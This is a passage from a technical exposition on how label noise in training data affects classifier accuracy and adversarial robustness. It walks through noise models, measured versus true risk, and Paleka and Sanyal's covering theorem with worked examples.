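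Classifiers can also learn the mistakes in the labels. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on the 1,428 ImageNet images with a clear correction. The network that ranked first on the recorded labels ranked 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. The way the images were selected may explain part of this reversal, because the suggested corrections came from the predictions of ResNet-50, which is closely related to ResNet-18. But the results of Volkov and colleagues are further evidence that classifiers learn wrong labels. Leaving out images that fit no class, EVA-02, the most accurate network they tested, named a correct class on 97% of the images whose recorded label was right and 34% of those whose recorded label was wrong. Its score against the original labels is so high that it must have repeated the wrong label on at least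 a third of the mislabelled images.

### A faulty source of examples

Learning theorists describe wrong labels as coming from a faulty source of examples. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), an honest source draws x from D and returns it with the label c(x), while a faulty source may return another label. The learner trains on examples from the faulty source, but it succeeds only if its classifier has low error on examples from the honest source, which carry the true labels.

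Faulty sources differ in how the mistakes arise:

- Under random classification noise, each label is wrong with the same probability η, which is below 1/2.
- Under Massart noise, the probability depends on the input but always stays below 1/2.
- Under malicious classification noise, chance decides which labels an adversary may change, and the adversary decides whether to change them.

Diochnos reserves the term "poisoning" for attackers who choose which training examples to corrupt.

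With two labels and random noise, a classifier's measured error is

measured error = η + (1 − 2η) · true error.

At a noise rate of 10%, a perfect classifier has a measured error of 10%, and one with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 14%. Because the measured error rises with the true error, random noise does not change which classifier looks better on average.

This guarantee does not extend to corrupted-instance risk. Let U be the share of inputs on which h changes its answer somewhere in the ball, and W the share on which it gives the same wrong answer throughout. The true risk is U + W. An input of the first kind counts as a failure whatever its recorded label. A stable right answer counts as a failure if the record is wrong, and a stable wrong answer counts as a failure unless the record is wrong. Adding these up gives

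measured risk = η + (1 − η) · U + (1 − 2η) · W.

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. A classifier with U = 30% and W = 0 then has a measured risk of 44%, while one with U = 0 and W = 35% has a measured risk of 41%. The second looks more robust, although its true risk is higher. This happens because wrong labels raise measured risk less for stably wrong classifiers than for unstable ones.

### Fitting the wrong labels

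Wrong labels in the training data can create adversarial examples, because large networks often train until they match every label, including the wrong ones. Theorists call this interpolation. They call it benign overfitting when a network interpolates and is still accurate on new inputs. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that benign overfitting happens only in certain settings.

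*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest case, a classifier that equals c everywhere except at the mislabelled training points. Like the classifier that was wrong only on an equator, it has no ordinary error if the inputs have a continuous distribution, but an attacker can move nearby inputs onto its mistakes.

For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all have the true label 0. A tenth of the training labels are wrong, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.01. Each wrong label then makes the inputs in an interval of length 0.02 vulnerable. With 100 training examples, about 18% of inputs are vulnerable. This rises to 86% with 1,000 examples and above 99.9% with 5,000. Collecting more data at the same noise rate makes this classifier less robust, while its ordinary error stays at zero.

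Sanyal and colleagues observed the effect in a network trained on 4,000 noisy copies of two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, with some labels flipped. When the copies barely varied, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and its adversarial error was low. When the copies varied more, the network fitted every label. In this case, over a range of noise rates, its test error stayed close to zero while its adversarial error rose sharply.

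Adversarial training can keep a network from fitting some wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, and an ordinary network fitted them all. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of MNIST's 60,000 training labels should have been wrong, so this network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels.

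Adversarially trained networks also tend to misclassify unusual examples with correct labels. A learner has only the image and the recorded label, so it may be unable to distinguish a rare kind of dog from a cat mislabelled "dog". Ignoring both unusual and mislabelled examples improves robustness but lowers accuracy on test images similar to the unusual ones.

### The covering theorem

The example on the line relied on inputs being evenly spread. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a result for any distribution on a bounded region. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover the region, where ρ is the attacker's budget. Suppose that there are two labels and that each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

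(8N/η) · ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4.

The proof has four steps:

1. Take the true class that holds at least half of the probability, and cover its inputs with N balls.
2. Discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the class. The discarded balls together hold at most half of it, so the remaining balls hold at least half.
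3. Each training example from this class has a chance of at least η/(2N) of landing in a given remaining ball with a wrong label. With enough examples, every remaining ball very probably contains a mislabelled one.
4. Two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart. The attacker can therefore move any input of the class in a remaining ball onto a mislabelled training point. These inputs make up at least half of a half, or 1/4.

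Paleka and Sanyal use the corrupted-instance definition, but their proof also works for the error-region definition. The mislabelled point has the same true label as the attacker's starting input, so the classifier's prediction at that point is wrong under both definitions.

On the line, 100 balls cover the interval at a budget of 0.01. For η = 10% and δ = 5%, Paleka and Sanyal's theorem requires about 66,000 examples to guarantee a risk of 25%, far more than the direct calculation suggests. An earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues guarantees a risk of 100% from about 7,600 examples, but it assumes that each ball holds a fair share of the data and contains only one true class. Paleka and Sanyal doubt that such balls exist for real images, and their theorem needs neither assumption.

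The argument can also be applied to just part of the data. If a tenth of all inputs fit inside a single ball of radius ρ/2, about 3,000 examples with 10% label noise guarantee a risk of at least 2.5%, regardless of the number of dimensions.

### Covering compared with concentration

Both this covering argument and the concentration theorems start from an error region and show that many or most inputs lie near it. The concentration theorems require the region to have enough probability, but it can have any shape. The covering argument works even if the region has zero probability, as long as its points are spread closely enough among the data.

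Each argument can therefore work where the other fails. The interval from 0 to 1 is not concentrated, yet 1,000 examples were enough to leave most of it vulnerable. The sphere in 1,000 dimensions is highly concentrated, but Paleka and Sanyal prove that on high-dimensional spheres a classifier can fit a very large number of noisy labels and remain robust. Their formula allows about 21,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. At a noise rate of 10%, about 2,100 of the labels are wrong, and the nearest mislabelled point is typically about 1.3 away from a random input. A classifier that errs only at those points has no ordinary error, so the concentration theorem does not apply to it either. If its errors instead filled 1% of the sphere, most inputs would be very close to an error.

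Images also have too many dimensions for the covering theorem. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it would need at least 10⁷⁸⁴ examples for MNIST at a budget of 0.2, but experiments show the harm with 50,000. They conclude that the way networks fit wrong labels must matter. In their illustration, the data lie along a line in a plane, and a classifier can fit each wrong label with a T-shaped region that is very narrow on the line but wide just above it. A small upward change then moves many correctly labelled inputs into the wide part. The example does not demonstrate that real networks behave this way. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a later analysis, also finds that fitting noise can greatly increase adversarial risk even when the true function is robust.

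### Random mistakes and human mistakes

An attacker who chooses which labels to corrupt has little advantage over random label noise. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random noise does at least half as much harm as the most harmful choice of wrong labels, if the random case gets twice the perturbation budget and more training data by a logarithmic factor.

Human labeling mistakes seem to harm robustness less than random label noise does. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each image's label was the majority vote of three annotators. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. On both datasets, random noise at the same rate made the network more vulnerable than the human mistakes did. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

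Their explanation is that people make more mistakes on unusual images, which have few close neighbours. Suppose half of all inputs belong to 10 common types and the other half to 10,000 rare ones, and an attacker can turn any input into any other of the same type. With 1,000 examples, 100 of them mislabelled at random, nearly every common type contains a wrong label, so about half of all inputs are vulnerable. If all 100 wrong labels fall on rare types instead, they affect about 100 of those types, making only 0.5% of inputs vulnerable.

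In CIFAR-10, the images that annotators mislabelled were less typical, judging by how much a network's performance on an image depended on having trained on it. Some of these labels may reflect real ambiguity in the small images. Such labels would also be less harmful, since few clear images would lie close to the ambiguous ones.

### When labels are random

The covering theorem assumes that every recorded label has a corresponding true label. If each recorded label is correct with probability above 1/2, the most probable recorded label is the true one, and the Bayes-optimal classifier equals c wherever D produces inputs. In an example from *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), the clean label depends on whether a number is at least 4, and the recorded label is wrong 20% of the time for even numbers and 10% for odd ones. The best classifier follows the clean rule, so its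 error region under that rule is empty, even though it disagrees with 15% of the recorded labels.

This link does not hold when labelers make systematic mistakes. If most people who label sidewinders call them horned vipers, the most probable recorded label is wrong, and collecting more labels will not correct it.

Other tasks may have no hidden label to recover. Two patients with identical test results can have different outcomes, so no function of the results is always right. Diochnos points out that a joint distribution of inputs and labels can represent either true labels that are themselves random or fixed true labels with noise added, so a 60–40 split in the data could come from either.

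If true labels are random, the error region can no longer be defined as the set of inputs on which h is wrong. One substitute is the set on which h differs from the Bayes-optimal classifier. The concentration theorems still apply to this set, but an attacker who moves an input into it only makes h output a less probable label. If the two possible labels have probabilities of 51% and 49%, this raises the chance of a mistake from 49% to 51%.

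Another substitute takes the size of the mistake into account. For each x, it uses the largest value in the ball of

Pr [ h(x′) is wrong ] − Pr [ the best possible answer at x′ is wrong ].

When c is deterministic, this difference is 1 inside the error region and 0 outside it, so its average over x is the ordinary error-region risk. The Bayes-optimal classifier always scores 0. Without the subtraction, it would score badly whenever the attacker could reach an input with an unpredictable label.

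This version still evaluates each answer at the input where h gives it, but corrupted-instance risk with random labels does not. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) explains that the risk at x depends on h's answers throughout the ball, so one cannot find the best classifier by choosing the most probable label at each input separately. Like the Bayes-optimal classifier, both substitutes are undetermined on inputs that D never produces.
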